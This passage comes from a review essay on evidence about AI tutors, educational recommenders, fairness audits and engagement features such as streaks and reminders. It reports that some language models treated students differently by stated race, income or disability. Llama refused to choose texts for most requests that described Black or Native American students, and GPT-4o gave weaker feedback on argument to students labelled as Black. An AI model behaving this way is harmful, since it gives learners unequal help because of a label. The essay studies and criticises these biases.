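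A current model would get nearly all of these problems right. That would raise practice scores further, but students who copy its answers would have no more reason to think, so the trial's main warning probably still holds. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between model versions. But the comparison it discusses is between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which is weak evidence about models from 2026.

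It is less clear why GPT Tutor did no better than a textbook. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers. But the chat records show that students sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem as the sessions went on, which is evidence against this explanation. GPT Tutor also both withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

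Students misjudged how the tools affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test than they would have without it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high achievers were too optimistic. A developer who relied on students' ratings would have seen no problem with either tool.

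### A trial in which an ordinary chatbot helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a more favourable result with an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They let about half of the students, chosen at random, use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o, also an old model by now. Everyone then took a test without help, and an unannounced one about a week later.

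| Unassisted test | Without AI | Gain from AI access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 56.3% | 7.2 points (0.28 SD) | 0.021 |
| One week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points (0.21 SD) | 0.068 |

The later gain is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The essays that students wrote without AI in the second session were also rated higher in the AI group, by 0.24 SD (p = 0.083).

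The immediate result is less secure than its p-value indicates, because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. Excluding students who admitted this reduced the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. The researchers found no violations in the second session, so the 0.21 SD figure is probably the better estimate, though imprecise.

The laboratory also removed one of the main temptations of AI, to finish early. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, and students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home they could have stopped once the essay was done. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of existing records from ALEKS, reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The study was not an experiment, and four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns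 ALEKS.

### Why handing over the essay reduces learning

Contractor and Reyes use a simple economic model to explain how the same chatbot can help one student and harm another. A student divides her effort between reading and writing:

knowledge = a × reading effort + b × writing effort

essay quality = writing effort + φ × knowledge

Here a and b are the knowledge she gains per unit of each kind of effort, and φ is how much her knowledge improves the essay. She values both knowledge and a good essay, but she dislikes effort, and dislikes each extra unit more than the last. AI can raise a by explaining what she reads. It can also write the essay, and then the essay's quality no longer depends on anything she does.

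In an invented example, a and b are 1 and φ is 0.5. She values a unit of knowledge and a unit of essay quality at 1 each. The burden of each kind of effort is half its square, so she keeps working until the added burden of one more unit of effort equals its value to her. Without AI, a unit of reading is worth 1 for the knowledge and 0.5 for the better essay, so her reading effort is 1.5. A unit of writing is worth 1 more than a unit of reading because it also improves the essay directly. Suppose AI explanations raise a to 1.5.

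| | Reading effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| AI explains | 2.25 | 2.50 | 5.88 |
| AI writes the essay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| AI explains and writes the essay | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.25 |

When AI writes the essay, the student writes and reads less, because she no longer needs to understand the topic to hand in good work. In the last row, her reading is 50% more productive than without AI, but she still learns less. How much a student learns depends on how much she values knowledge as well as on what the chatbot can do. A student who valued knowledge twice as much would learn slightly more, with 6.5 units against 6.0.

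The chat records from the experiment fit this account. Of the students who used AI, 61% only had it work with them, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% only had it do the work for them. Most of the rest did both. A week later, the first group scored 0.24 SD above students without AI, and the second group 0.24 SD below. The second group's essays had been 1.50 SD better while the students had AI, but were 0.14 SD worse without it.

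This comparison is much weaker than the main one because the students chose how to use AI. Those who had it write their essays may have cared less about the topic, and they also spent 15% less time on the task. There were only about six of them, 9% of the roughly 70 students who used the ChatGPT account. Neither group's difference in test scores is statistically significant.

### Why the experiments disagree

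Contractor and Reyes also surveyed 14 other randomised studies that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They give three reasons why individual results are hard to compare:

- **The tool.** Some studies test an ordinary chatbot, while others test a system with special prompts or limits.
- **The alternative.** A chatbot may look good beside a textbook and poor beside a skilled teacher. The Taipei trial compared two versions of the same AI tutor, so it says nothing about whether having the tutor was better than having none.
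- **The time.** If students can stop when they like, the result combines how much they learn per minute with how many minutes they work.

How learners use the tool also matters. The survey identified six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards a particular way of using the same AI, which avoids the weakness of comparing students who chose for themselves how to use it. In four of them, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking raised later test scores. The gain was 0.18 SD in the Turkish trial (GPT Tutor compared with GPT Base), 0.22 SD from written guidance, 0.13 to 0.14 SD from requiring learners to take notes, and 0.78 SD from a structured series of prompts. In one of the other two experiments, students learned no more from a tutor designed to guide them than from ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve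 their exam scores.

Teaching students to use a chatbot well often helps, but advice alone doesn't work reliably. Many students need this teaching. A survey of American college students in science and technology, cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, found that 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

### NUMI: giving pupils a reason to use the help

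A program can also make copying less useful. In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested this in Tennessee with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, who all used NUMI, a maths program with videos, exercises and worked solutions. The researchers randomly gave some pupils a chatbot designed to guide them without giving direct answers. Separately, they required some pupils to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Under this rule, a pupil who got an answer from the chatbot would still have to solve the next question alone.

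The three-in-a-row rule made pupils practise more. On the first exercise, it raised the share who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points. But on its own it produced no clear improvement on a test a week later, which is another reason to doubt that three correct answers show mastery.

The chatbot slowed pupils down on the first exercise, where they completed about one fewer question and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each one. But after a mistake, their next attempt was more likely to be right. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the chatbot scored about three percentage points higher a week later on material they had practised in the first exercise, but no higher on the matching material they had not practised.

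Three points is about as much as pupils gained from practising at all, so the effect is not trivial for a single session. But it is only marginally significant, and it is the most favourable of several comparisons. The trial is useful because its comparison group had the same program without the chatbot, so an improvement is more likely to come from the chatbot than from the exercises.

### Tools designed by university teachers

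Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, with 55 classes and 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Each instructor designed an AI tool for their own class, such as a coach that asked questions, a tutor that set practice problems, or a simulated business person for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools either immediately or at least one term later, and compared each class's results with its own results from earlier years.

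Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers analysed individual students (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD when they analysed class averages. The researchers excluded ten sets of class results from exams on which students might have used AI, which they had not planned to do. The exclusion was sensible because such exams don't measure unassisted ability, but choices made after a trial begins leave more room for a favourable result.

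The trial found no detectable change in students' course ratings or in their engagement, which was measured by attendance, homework or online activity, depending on the class. Both estimates were slightly negative, and the engagement estimate was imprecise, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.20 SD. A university that judged the tools by use or satisfaction would have missed the gain in learning.

Li and colleagues attribute their success to letting instructors design the tools. That is plausible, but no class in the trial received a centrally designed tool for comparison, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. The instructors had also volunteered and had technical help from the researchers. Even so, it was hard to control what help the chatbot gave. One instructor changed the prompt several times and reported that "it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

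### StudentBench: AI and human tutors

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the trial with the newest models, took place in summer 2026. It tested 13 AI tutors using questions modelled on the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. The tutors' models included GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The analysis covered 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23. Each took a test in maths or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test without help.

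Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The researchers had defined the two kinds of tutoring as equivalent if the whole interval lay within about 4.1 points of zero, so the result met this definition. The result for maths alone also met it, but the result for verbal reasoning did not. In verbal reasoning, students with human tutors had the highest average gain.

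The study analysed only 135 transcripts of human tutoring, against 1,971 of AI tutoring, and its calculations suggest that a few tutors taught many of the human sessions. Students took the second test straight after the lesson, so the results don't show what they remembered later. They also had no homework that they could have asked the AI to do for them. StudentBench shows that current models can teach well for an hour when the student has come to learn, which is consistent with the Turkish trial.

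AI was also far cheaper. The cheapest model cost about seven cents per session, while the researchers assumed $75 an hour for a human tutor.

### Wrong and ill-fitting suggestions

Current models still make mistakes when they write practice material. In StudentBench, students disputed about 11% of the answers that GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, gave for its own maths practice problems. The students must have been wrong in some of these cases, but a learner who can't tell whether the model's answer is wrong may lose confidence in a correct method.

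Hints from earlier models needed a lot of checking. Vanacore and colleagues report that human experts discarded between 25% and 47% of the hints GPT-3.5 wrote for one study, depending on the topic. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, students who received the remaining hints improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for students who got no help. In a later study, GPT-4 checked its own hints and rejected 14%, and human reviewers found no further errors.

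Tutors can also check a chatbot's messages during a lesson. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of Google's LearnLM in five British secondary schools. Human tutors read each message before it went to a pupil and approved the vast majority without edits. When a pupil uses a chatbot at home, no tutor checks its messages first.

A suggestion can be factually correct and still unsuitable. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* describes research by Candace Walkington and colleagues on seven maths teachers, with 521 pupils between them, who used ChatGPT to fit problems to pupils' interests. For a lesson on radius and diameter, it suggested Minecraft, a game whose world is made of blocks and has no true circles. The suggestion suited the pupils' tastes but not the lesson, a mistake that a recommender built for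 engagement might also make. The problems were often too broad even for pupils' tastes, because pupils wanted a particular game or character and got a problem about video games in general. Teachers could reject or rewrite such problems, but this took some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Chatbots can also misread data about learners. Ahmed, Kayaduman and colleagues, in *User-centric Evaluation of GenAI Alignment and Recommendations based on Predictive Learning Analytics*, gave ChatGPT-4 the results of 136 studies that predicted students' success from data such as their activity on a course website. They asked it to turn each set of results into advice for students. Two evaluators rated the advice as generally accurate, clear and practical, but weak on the needs of disadvantaged students and on encouraging deeper thinking. The model left out many of the measures when a study used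 a lot of them, and it often misinterpreted or ignored measures with unclear names.

A chatbot can give bad advice even when its model's predictions are accurate, because a habit that predicts good marks may not cause them. For example, it might tell a struggling student to log in every day only because students with good marks do so.

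## Fairness across groups of learners

An educational recommender can work well on average and still serve some learners badly. Group fairness means that errors, recommendations or outcomes are comparable across groups, such as girls and boys or native and non-native speakers. Individual fairness means treating similar people alike, whatever group they belong to. Developers can measure each kind in many ways, and Rampisela (2025) warns in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that they often don't know which recommendations would get the best or worst possible score.

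### Four things that can be unequal

Suppose a program tests two groups, each with 50 pupils who can't yet add fractions, and sends a lesson to every pupil whose estimated skill is low. Four measures describe how well it serves each group:

- **Prediction error:** pupils passed without the skill ÷ pupils who lack the skill
- **Recommendation quality:** pupils sent a suitable lesson ÷ pupils sent any lesson
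- **Use:** pupils who finish the suitable lesson ÷ pupils sent one
- **Learning gain:** share who pass an unassisted test with the program − share who would pass without it

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lack the skill | 50 | 50 |
| Passed by mistake | 5 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Sent a lesson | 45 | 45 |
| Sent a suitable lesson | 40 (89%) | 30 (67%) |
| Finished it | 30 (75%) | 12 (40%) |
| Learned the skill | 20 | 8 |

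If none of these pupils would have learned the skill without the program, the gain is 40 percentage points in group A and 16 in group B. The error rates are the same for both groups, so an evaluator checking the learner model would find nothing wrong. The difference in gains could arise, for example, if the lessons are all in English and fewer pupils in group B read English well.

Small disadvantages also compound, because a pupil has to get through every stage to benefit. If a group does 10% worse than another at each of four stages, its final gain is about a third lower (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

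Learning gains matter most, but they are the hardest of the four to compare. In a trial with two groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference between their gains is twice that of the average gain. Researchers therefore need about four times as many learners to measure the difference as precisely as the average. This is partly why the Taipei trial could show that its adaptive order helped on average, but not that it helped beginners more than others.

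### Comparing what pupils are offered

It is much easier to compare how groups respond to their recommendations. Drushchak, Tyshchenko and Polyakovska (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI in Education*, describe such an audit in the Mesquite school district in Texas, where their company built a system that suggests books, videos, clubs and volunteering. Pupils can mark each suggestion as good or bad, and the audit compares precision between groups:

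precision = suggestions marked good ÷ all suggestions marked

The developers investigate any gap above 0.1 if each group has at least ten active users. They found seven such gaps, ranging from 0.12 to 0.19. The largest were between girls and boys for volunteering and between racial groups for library videos. The gap between immigrant and other pupils for library videos was 0.15.

Among the volunteering recommendations, the developers looked at two litter clean-ups that boys in particular had rejected. They concluded that the recommendations were not biased because the system had suggested the clean-ups to both sexes for the same reasons, such as an interest in the environment. Matching reasons are not enough to show this. As the developers themselves acknowledge, the system could have estimated pupils' interests less accurately for one sex, and its reasons would then be wrong more often for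 that sex.

The threshold of ten users is also very low. If ten pupils in each group mark one suggestion each, and the true precision is 0.7 in both groups, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.2, so a gap of 0.19 could easily be due to chance. A higher threshold would make the results more reliable but would exclude more of the smallest groups, such as homeless pupils, from the audit.

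### Equal opportunities in course recommendations

In *Equality of Learning Opportunity via Individual Fairness in Personalized Recommendations*, Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2021) score the contents of each learner's list of recommended courses from 0 to 1 on seven principles drawn from curriculum design.

| Principle | A list scores highly if |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | its mix of subjects matches the learner's past courses |
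| Validity | its courses have had recent updates |
| Learnability | it covers all difficulty levels evenly |
| Variety | its courses include several formats, such as videos and articles |
| Quality | past learners rated its courses highly |
| Manageability | its courses have few students |
| Affordability | its courses are cheap |

Affordability, for example, is the average over the list of:

(highest fee on the platform − course's fee) ÷ (highest fee − lowest fee)

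If fees range from 0 to 200, a list with one course at 50 and one at 150 scores (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.5. The platform sets a target for each principle, and two formulas then combine the scores:

consistency = 1 − average gap between the targets and the list's scores

equality = 1 − Gini index of all learners' consistency scores

Economists use the Gini index to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything.

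Marras and colleagues tested ten recommenders on data from a real course platform, covering 43,021 learners and 24,321 courses. They set every target to 1 and had each recommender suggest ten courses per learner. The table shows five of the ten recommenders. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 1 and is higher when the courses a learner went on to take appear near the top of the list.

| Recommender | Accuracy | Consistency | Equality |
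|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular courses | 0.035 | 0.516 | 0.795 |
| Random courses | 0.000 | 0.586 | 0.872 |
| Collaborative filtering (similar users) | 0.012 | 0.618 | 0.885 |
| Content-based filtering | 0.042 | 0.699 | 0.959 |
| Hybrid of the two methods | 0.013 | 0.717 | 0.969 |

Recommending the most popular courses to everyone was less equal than recommending courses at random. Popular courses were recent and highly rated, but often expensive and unlike what a learner had taken before. Content-based filtering was the most accurate method and one of the most equal. Part of its advantage may come from the scoring, because familiarity depends on the same kind of course information that the method uses to choose courses.

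With most recommenders, learners whose earlier courses met the principles also tended to get recommendations that met them. Personalisation can therefore preserve an existing inequality.

To reduce the inequality, Marras and colleagues re-rank each list after the recommender has produced its predictions. They fill the ten places one at a time, each time choosing the course with the highest value of:

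(1 − λ) × predicted relevance to the learner + λ × consistency of the list with this course added

Suppose course X has a relevance of 0.8 and would give the list a consistency of 0.60, while course Y has a relevance of 0.7 and would give it a consistency of 0.75. X scores higher when λ is 0.2 (0.76 to 0.71), but Y scores higher when λ is 0.5 (0.725 to 0.70).

Marras and colleagues found that re-ranking raised consistency and equality for all the recommenders they tried it on. Familiarity, variety and affordability improved, but course ratings fell for most recommenders. The researchers describe the loss of personalisation as negligible. However, content-based filtering, the most accurate method before re-ranking, was one of the two that lost the most accuracy.

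The new lists can be very different from the old ones. One learner's list kept only five of its ten courses, and the average fee fell from about 153 to 59. The new list also had more courses aimed specifically at beginners or intermediate learners. But its first course had over 414,000 students, and the list's content was slightly older on average.

No learners took part in this study, so we don't know whether they would choose the new courses or learn more from them. Some of the principles are also crude. A list that covers all levels evenly gets the highest learnability score, even for a beginner who can't follow most of it. The equality score would be perfect if everyone's recommendations were equally bad, although in this data the more equal recommenders also tended to have higher consistency.

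### When only the student's stated identity changes

Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same work or request several times and changing only the description of the student. Any systematic difference in its replies must come from the description.

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested nine language models using 27 student characteristics, such as "low-income" or "physically disabled". In one task, the model chose which of several ready-made explanations, from simple to advanced, would suit the student. In another, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the school grade needed to read it.

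The three main models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) treated students differently by income, disability, race, sex, religion and national origin. The differences did not always follow stereotypes. GPT-4o chose harder texts for disabled students than for others, but wrote simpler ones for them. It explained exchange rates using apples and oranges for a low-income student and international business for a high-income one. Llama refused to choose a text for more than 90% of requests that described the student as Black or Native American, and for fewer than 20% of requests about any other group.

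Weissburg and colleagues report the most bias by income and disability and the least by sex and race. That ranking is hard to interpret because of how they calculated it. Their formula divides each difference by the spread of the averages within the same set of groups:

standardised score = (group's average level − mean of the groups' averages) ÷ SD of the groups' averages

Suppose a model chooses average levels of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 for low-, middle- and high-income students. Their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Levels of 1, 3 and 5 would give the same scores, although a model that chose them would treat these students far more unequally. The study is good evidence that differences exist, but its bias scores don't show how large they are.

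In a later experiment, reported in *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models for feedback on 600 real essays by American eighth-graders, varying the description of the student. For each description, they identified the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback from that given to a comparison student, then measured what share of the feedback those words made up.

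| Description added | Share of words without it | Increase with it (percentage points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 | 73% |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 3.8 | 78% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 | 102% |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | 2.4 | 22% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 | 118% |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 | 181% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 | 59% |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 | 9% |

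Some of each increase is built into the method, because the researchers chose the words for being more common in that feedback, so the words themselves are more informative. Feedback for English learners contained "spelling", "verb" and "apostrophe" more often, and "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often. Feedback for Black students contained "powerful" and "great" more often, and "unclear" and "evidence" less often. The essays were identical, so the students' writing can't explain why they got less help with their arguments.

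When the prompt included only a name typical of a group, the effects were smaller and less consistent. That is somewhat reassuring, because most pupils who use a chatbot don't begin by stating their race. School software, however, may add details from a pupil's record to the prompt.

A change in feedback is not always unfair, since a pupil with a learning disability may benefit from shorter sentences and one suggestion at a time. Tan and colleagues did not have pupils revise their essays, so their study can't show which kind of feedback would have helped more. But the models changed their feedback based only on a label, whereas a teacher would adjust to the particular pupil's difficulties.

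In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whole tutoring conversations in maths, physics and chemistry. They told five AI tutors, including GPT-5-mini, the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. Another language model played the student without this information, so any consistent difference came from the tutor. A third model judged whether the tutor had, for example, identified mistakes, given away answers or suggested a useful next step.

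For each pair of groups, the researchers compared conversations about the same question and ranked the differences by size. They then calculated:

r = (ranks favouring one group − ranks favouring the other) ÷ all ranks

An r of 0 means no overall advantage. The study's threshold for a gap large enough to matter is 0.10, a split of 55 to 45. First language and immigration background produced larger gaps than gender and income. The smallest model treated groups most consistently, while the four more capable models all had wide gaps. Training a model specifically to tutor well changed where the bias appeared but did not remove it.

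Some of the individual gaps may be due to chance. Five tutors, three subjects, four characteristics and nine measures make at least 540 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues count a violation whenever a 95% confidence interval excludes zero, so about 27 would appear by chance even if no tutor were biased. Because the students are simulated, the study also can't show whether differences in tutoring lead to differences in learning.

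Evidence on grading is more limited. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT scored the same third-grade essay higher when the prompt described the student as White rather than Black. One pair of scores can't establish a pattern, because a chatbot may score the same essay differently when asked twice. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in earlier tests of how models select students, the size and even the direction of bias differed between model versions. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the results are mainly a reason to test whichever model a school uses.

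### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to predict which students in grades six to nine will fail to graduate on time, so that schools can help them. It uses information such as test scores, attendance and disciplinary records, as well as race and family income. The system raises the same problem as any recommender that uses predictions to decide who gets help, though it does not choose lessons.

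The Markup, an American news organisation, investigated the system in *False Alarm* (2023). Nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong. The state's own analysis had found that the rate of false alarms, meaning warnings about students who do graduate, was 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for White students.

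Such a gap can arise even when a warning is equally reliable for both groups. Suppose that, in each of two groups of 1,000 students, those with a warning have a 40% chance of dropping out and the others have a 5% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a warning | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, graduate | 60 | 240 |
| Students without a warning | 900 | 600 |
| Of these, graduate | 855 | 570 |
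| False alarms ÷ all who graduate | 60 ÷ 915 = 7% | 240 ÷ 810 = 30% |

A warning is equally reliable in both groups, but a future graduate in group B is more than four times as likely to get one. The state could equalise the false alarm rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but the warnings would then no longer be equally reliable. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if two groups drop out at different rates, an imperfect prediction can't make warnings equally reliable in both and also equalise the rates of false alarms and missed cases.

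Which kind of equality matters more depends on what happens after a warning. If the student gets extra tutoring, a false alarm mostly wastes money, but if teachers come to expect less of her, it harms a student who was on course to graduate. Black students in Wisconsin would bear much more of that harm.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the system helped students. Using nearly a decade of data, the researchers found that it ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate the effect of the label, they compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. These students should be nearly identical apart from the label, so the label probably caused any difference in their graduation rates. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage,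 but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

They also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about students' schools and districts. A student's surroundings largely determine the risk of dropping out, so individual scores add little. If they are right, Wisconsin could avoid labelling individual children and focus on finding forms of help that work.

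### Who uses the software enough to benefit

In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), the education writer Laurence Holt pointed out that publishers of maths programs often report results only for students who used the program as recommended. A Khan Academy study found a benefit of 0.26 SD for such students, but they were only about 5% of those studied. Holt found the same kind of reporting in studies of i-Ready and other programs.

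If the other 95% gained nothing, the average benefit across all students would be:

0.05 × 0.26 = 0.013 SD

This is too small to notice in a classroom. The true average could be higher, since lighter users may have gained something, or lower, if the 5% were already more diligent.

Unequal use can widen gaps between groups even if the software works equally well for everyone who uses it. Suppose that any pupil who uses the software regularly gains 0.26 SD, and that 10% of richer pupils and 2% of poorer pupils use it regularly. The richer group then gains 0.026 SD on average and the poorer group 0.005 SD. Holt suspects that the children who benefit most from these programs are those who need them least. Similarly, personalisation in Freadom mainly benefited children who already read a lot on the app.

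A school deciding what to buy needs to know the average gain among all pupils who receive the program, because it can't buy the software only for those who will use it well. Publishers can fairly point out that no program works if pupils don't use it, and that schools control much of the timetable. The Mindspark labs in Rajasthan, which ran during the school day, support this argument.

New learners, whom the Freadom trial left out, also benefit less from personalisation. In schools, pupils with short records are often recent arrivals in the country or children who move house frequently, so a system that works poorly for new learners is likely to disadvantage these groups. Weissburg and colleagues suggest that a chatbot is most likely to rely on a stereotype in its first conversations with a student, before it has evidence of what she can do. One solution is to begin with a short diagnostic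 test. In Mesquite, the system starts from pupils' interests and aptitudes and doesn't need a history of ratings.

An average can hide whether disabled learners can use an item at all. Marras and colleagues reward variety of formats partly because some learners have difficulty with text or video. But a list with many videos and podcasts gets a high score for variety even if none has captions, and a deaf learner could use very little of it. A system would serve her better if it required captions when choosing items.

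Language affects every stage of recommendation. A pupil who is new to English may fail a maths question because of its wording, receive an easier lesson than she needs and then struggle to read that lesson too. Chatbots can respond in the learner's own language, but they need to identify it first. In Weissburg and colleagues' experiments, models often answered in Spanish when an English prompt described the student as Hispanic without mentioning what language the student spoke.

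### Should the system know which group a learner belongs to?

Marras and colleagues deliberately ignore sensitive attributes such as race and gender. They argue that groups can have equal averages while some individuals get very poor recommendations, and that platforms often lack data on these attributes. The experiments with language models strengthen their case, because mentioning a student's race was enough to change the models' feedback. Collecting less information also protects students' privacy.

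The best argument for collecting demographic data is that a school can't find a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to them. Nobody could have discovered the difference in false alarms in Wisconsin without data on race. Leaving the data out of a model also doesn't guarantee that students' backgrounds won't affect its output. Weissburg and colleagues cite research in which models inferred students' backgrounds from their essays, names and school postcodes.

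Schools can avoid much of this conflict by using sensitive attributes to audit the software but excluding them from the data it uses to choose lessons. When a pupil needs different treatment, the school can record the specific need, such as "needs captions" or "reads best in Polish", so that the software doesn't have to infer it from a label like "disabled" or "immigrant".

Some researchers try to improve fairness without collecting demographic attributes. Yu and colleagues describe FairWISA, a method that infers hidden groups from learners' data and retrains the learner model to treat them more fairly. This could help a platform that holds no demographic records. But the inferred groups may not match the groups that parents care about or the law protects, so someone would still have to check the results against those groups.

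### Equal results or better results for the lowest?

Suppose a program currently raises the test scores of group A by 10 points and of group B by 4. The developers can replace it with one of two new versions:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current program | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Version 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 13 | 6 | 7 |

Version 1 equalises the gains, mostly by making the program worse for group A. Version 2 widens the gap but gives group B its best result.

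People who want to raise the lowest result would choose version 2. They can point out that pupils in group B don't benefit when someone else learns less. This argument works well for skills such as reading, which is valuable however well other people read.

The argument for version 1 is that education is also a competition. If universities and employers pick the highest scorers, group B's chances depend on how its scores compare with group A's, and version 2 leaves group B further behind than before. The case for equality is therefore stronger for a program that prepares pupils for a competitive entrance exam than for one that teaches young children to read.

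Schools can often do better than either version by keeping the current program and giving group B more time or teaching. This costs money, but it raises the lowest result without taking anything from other pupils. Reporting only the gap between groups could hide the difference between this solution and version 1, so companies should also publish each group's result.

### Do corrections last?

A system that retrains on new data learns partly from the effects of its own decisions, which can undo a correction. Suppose a group of students has a 40% risk of dropping out without help and a 20% risk with it, and a school helps anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. In the first year, the students get help and 20% drop out. The developers retrain the model on that year's results without recording who got help. The model now predicts a 20% risk, the school withdraws the help, and the dropout rate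 rises to 40%. To prevent this, the developers would have to record who got help and predict the risk without it.

A 2026 simulation offers some evidence that corrections for popularity bias can last. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach repeatedly retrained recommenders for films, music and shopping. In each round, every simulated user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and rated it, and the system added that rating to its data. Without correction, most recommenders increasingly concentrated on popular items. Two re-ranking methods reduced this bias. On a large film dataset, the improvement lasted throughout the simulation, but only when the re-ranking was strong.

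The same corrections sometimes had little effect on shopping data, which had ratings for about 0.4% of all possible pairs of users and items, compared with about 3.4% for the film data. They may also have little effect in education, because the course data that Marras and colleagues used covered only 0.05% of possible pairs.

The simulation also measured fairness between popular and unpopular items, not between learners. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a closer parallel, in which Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends professional contacts. Corrections made the recommendations fairer overall, but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run, possibly because equal recommendations don't make up for the contacts people missed earlier. Similarly, a pupil who has missed a year of suitable lessons would need extra teaching to catch up, even if her recommendations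 were now perfect.

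## Motivation, stress, dependence and privacy

A program can raise every group's test scores and still leave pupils anxious or tired of the subject. Learner wellbeing covers six measurable things: enjoyment, anxiety, sense of control, sleep, relationships, and willingness to go on learning. Questionnaires can measure most of them. In *Emotions in Action*, for instance, Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026) asked pupils who had played a science game how much they enjoyed it and how competent and pressured they felt. Diaries can record sleep, and enrolment in the next optional course is a fair sign of willingness to continue.

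Trials of recommenders seldom measure sleep, relationships or later willingness to learn. The main results of the Freadom, Taipei and Mindspark trials were about use or test scores, so they would not have shown whether any of these programs kept children up late.

### Streaks, leaderboards and reminders

A streak is the number of days in a row on which a learner has used an app, and it usually returns to zero if she misses one. It rewards regularity more than effort. A learner who does one lesson a day, six days a week, completes 312 lessons in a year but never has a streak longer than six, while one who does an easy lesson every day for two months has a streak of about 60. The longer the streak, the more a learner loses by missing a day, so if she hasn't used the app by late evening, she has a good reason to do the shortest lesson she can find.

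Learners earn points for each activity, and leaderboards rank them by their points. Even if every pupil's test score rises, half of a class of 30 will still be in the bottom 15.

Reminders bring learners back to a learning app. In 2020 Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles published the bandit algorithm that Duolingo used to choose which prewritten reminder to send each learner. On its blog, Duolingo describes the algorithm's "payout" as getting a learner to complete a lesson. The dataset that Duolingo released with the paper covers 200 million reminders and records whether each user "converted within 2 hours".

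Many keen learners would do a lesson whatever the reminder said, so the algorithm compares each reminder with others sent to similar learners:

score = (completion rate with this reminder − rate with other reminders) ÷ rate with other reminders

Suppose 60% of learners complete a lesson after a reminder about their streak, and 59% of similar learners complete one after any other reminder. The streak reminder's score is 0.01 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.02. A general reminder that raises completion from 20% to 22% scores 0.10, although far fewer learners complete a lesson after it.

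Reminders also lose their effect with repetition, so the algorithm subtracts a penalty that fades over time:

adjusted score = score − penalty × 0.5^(days since the learner last saw it ÷ half-life)

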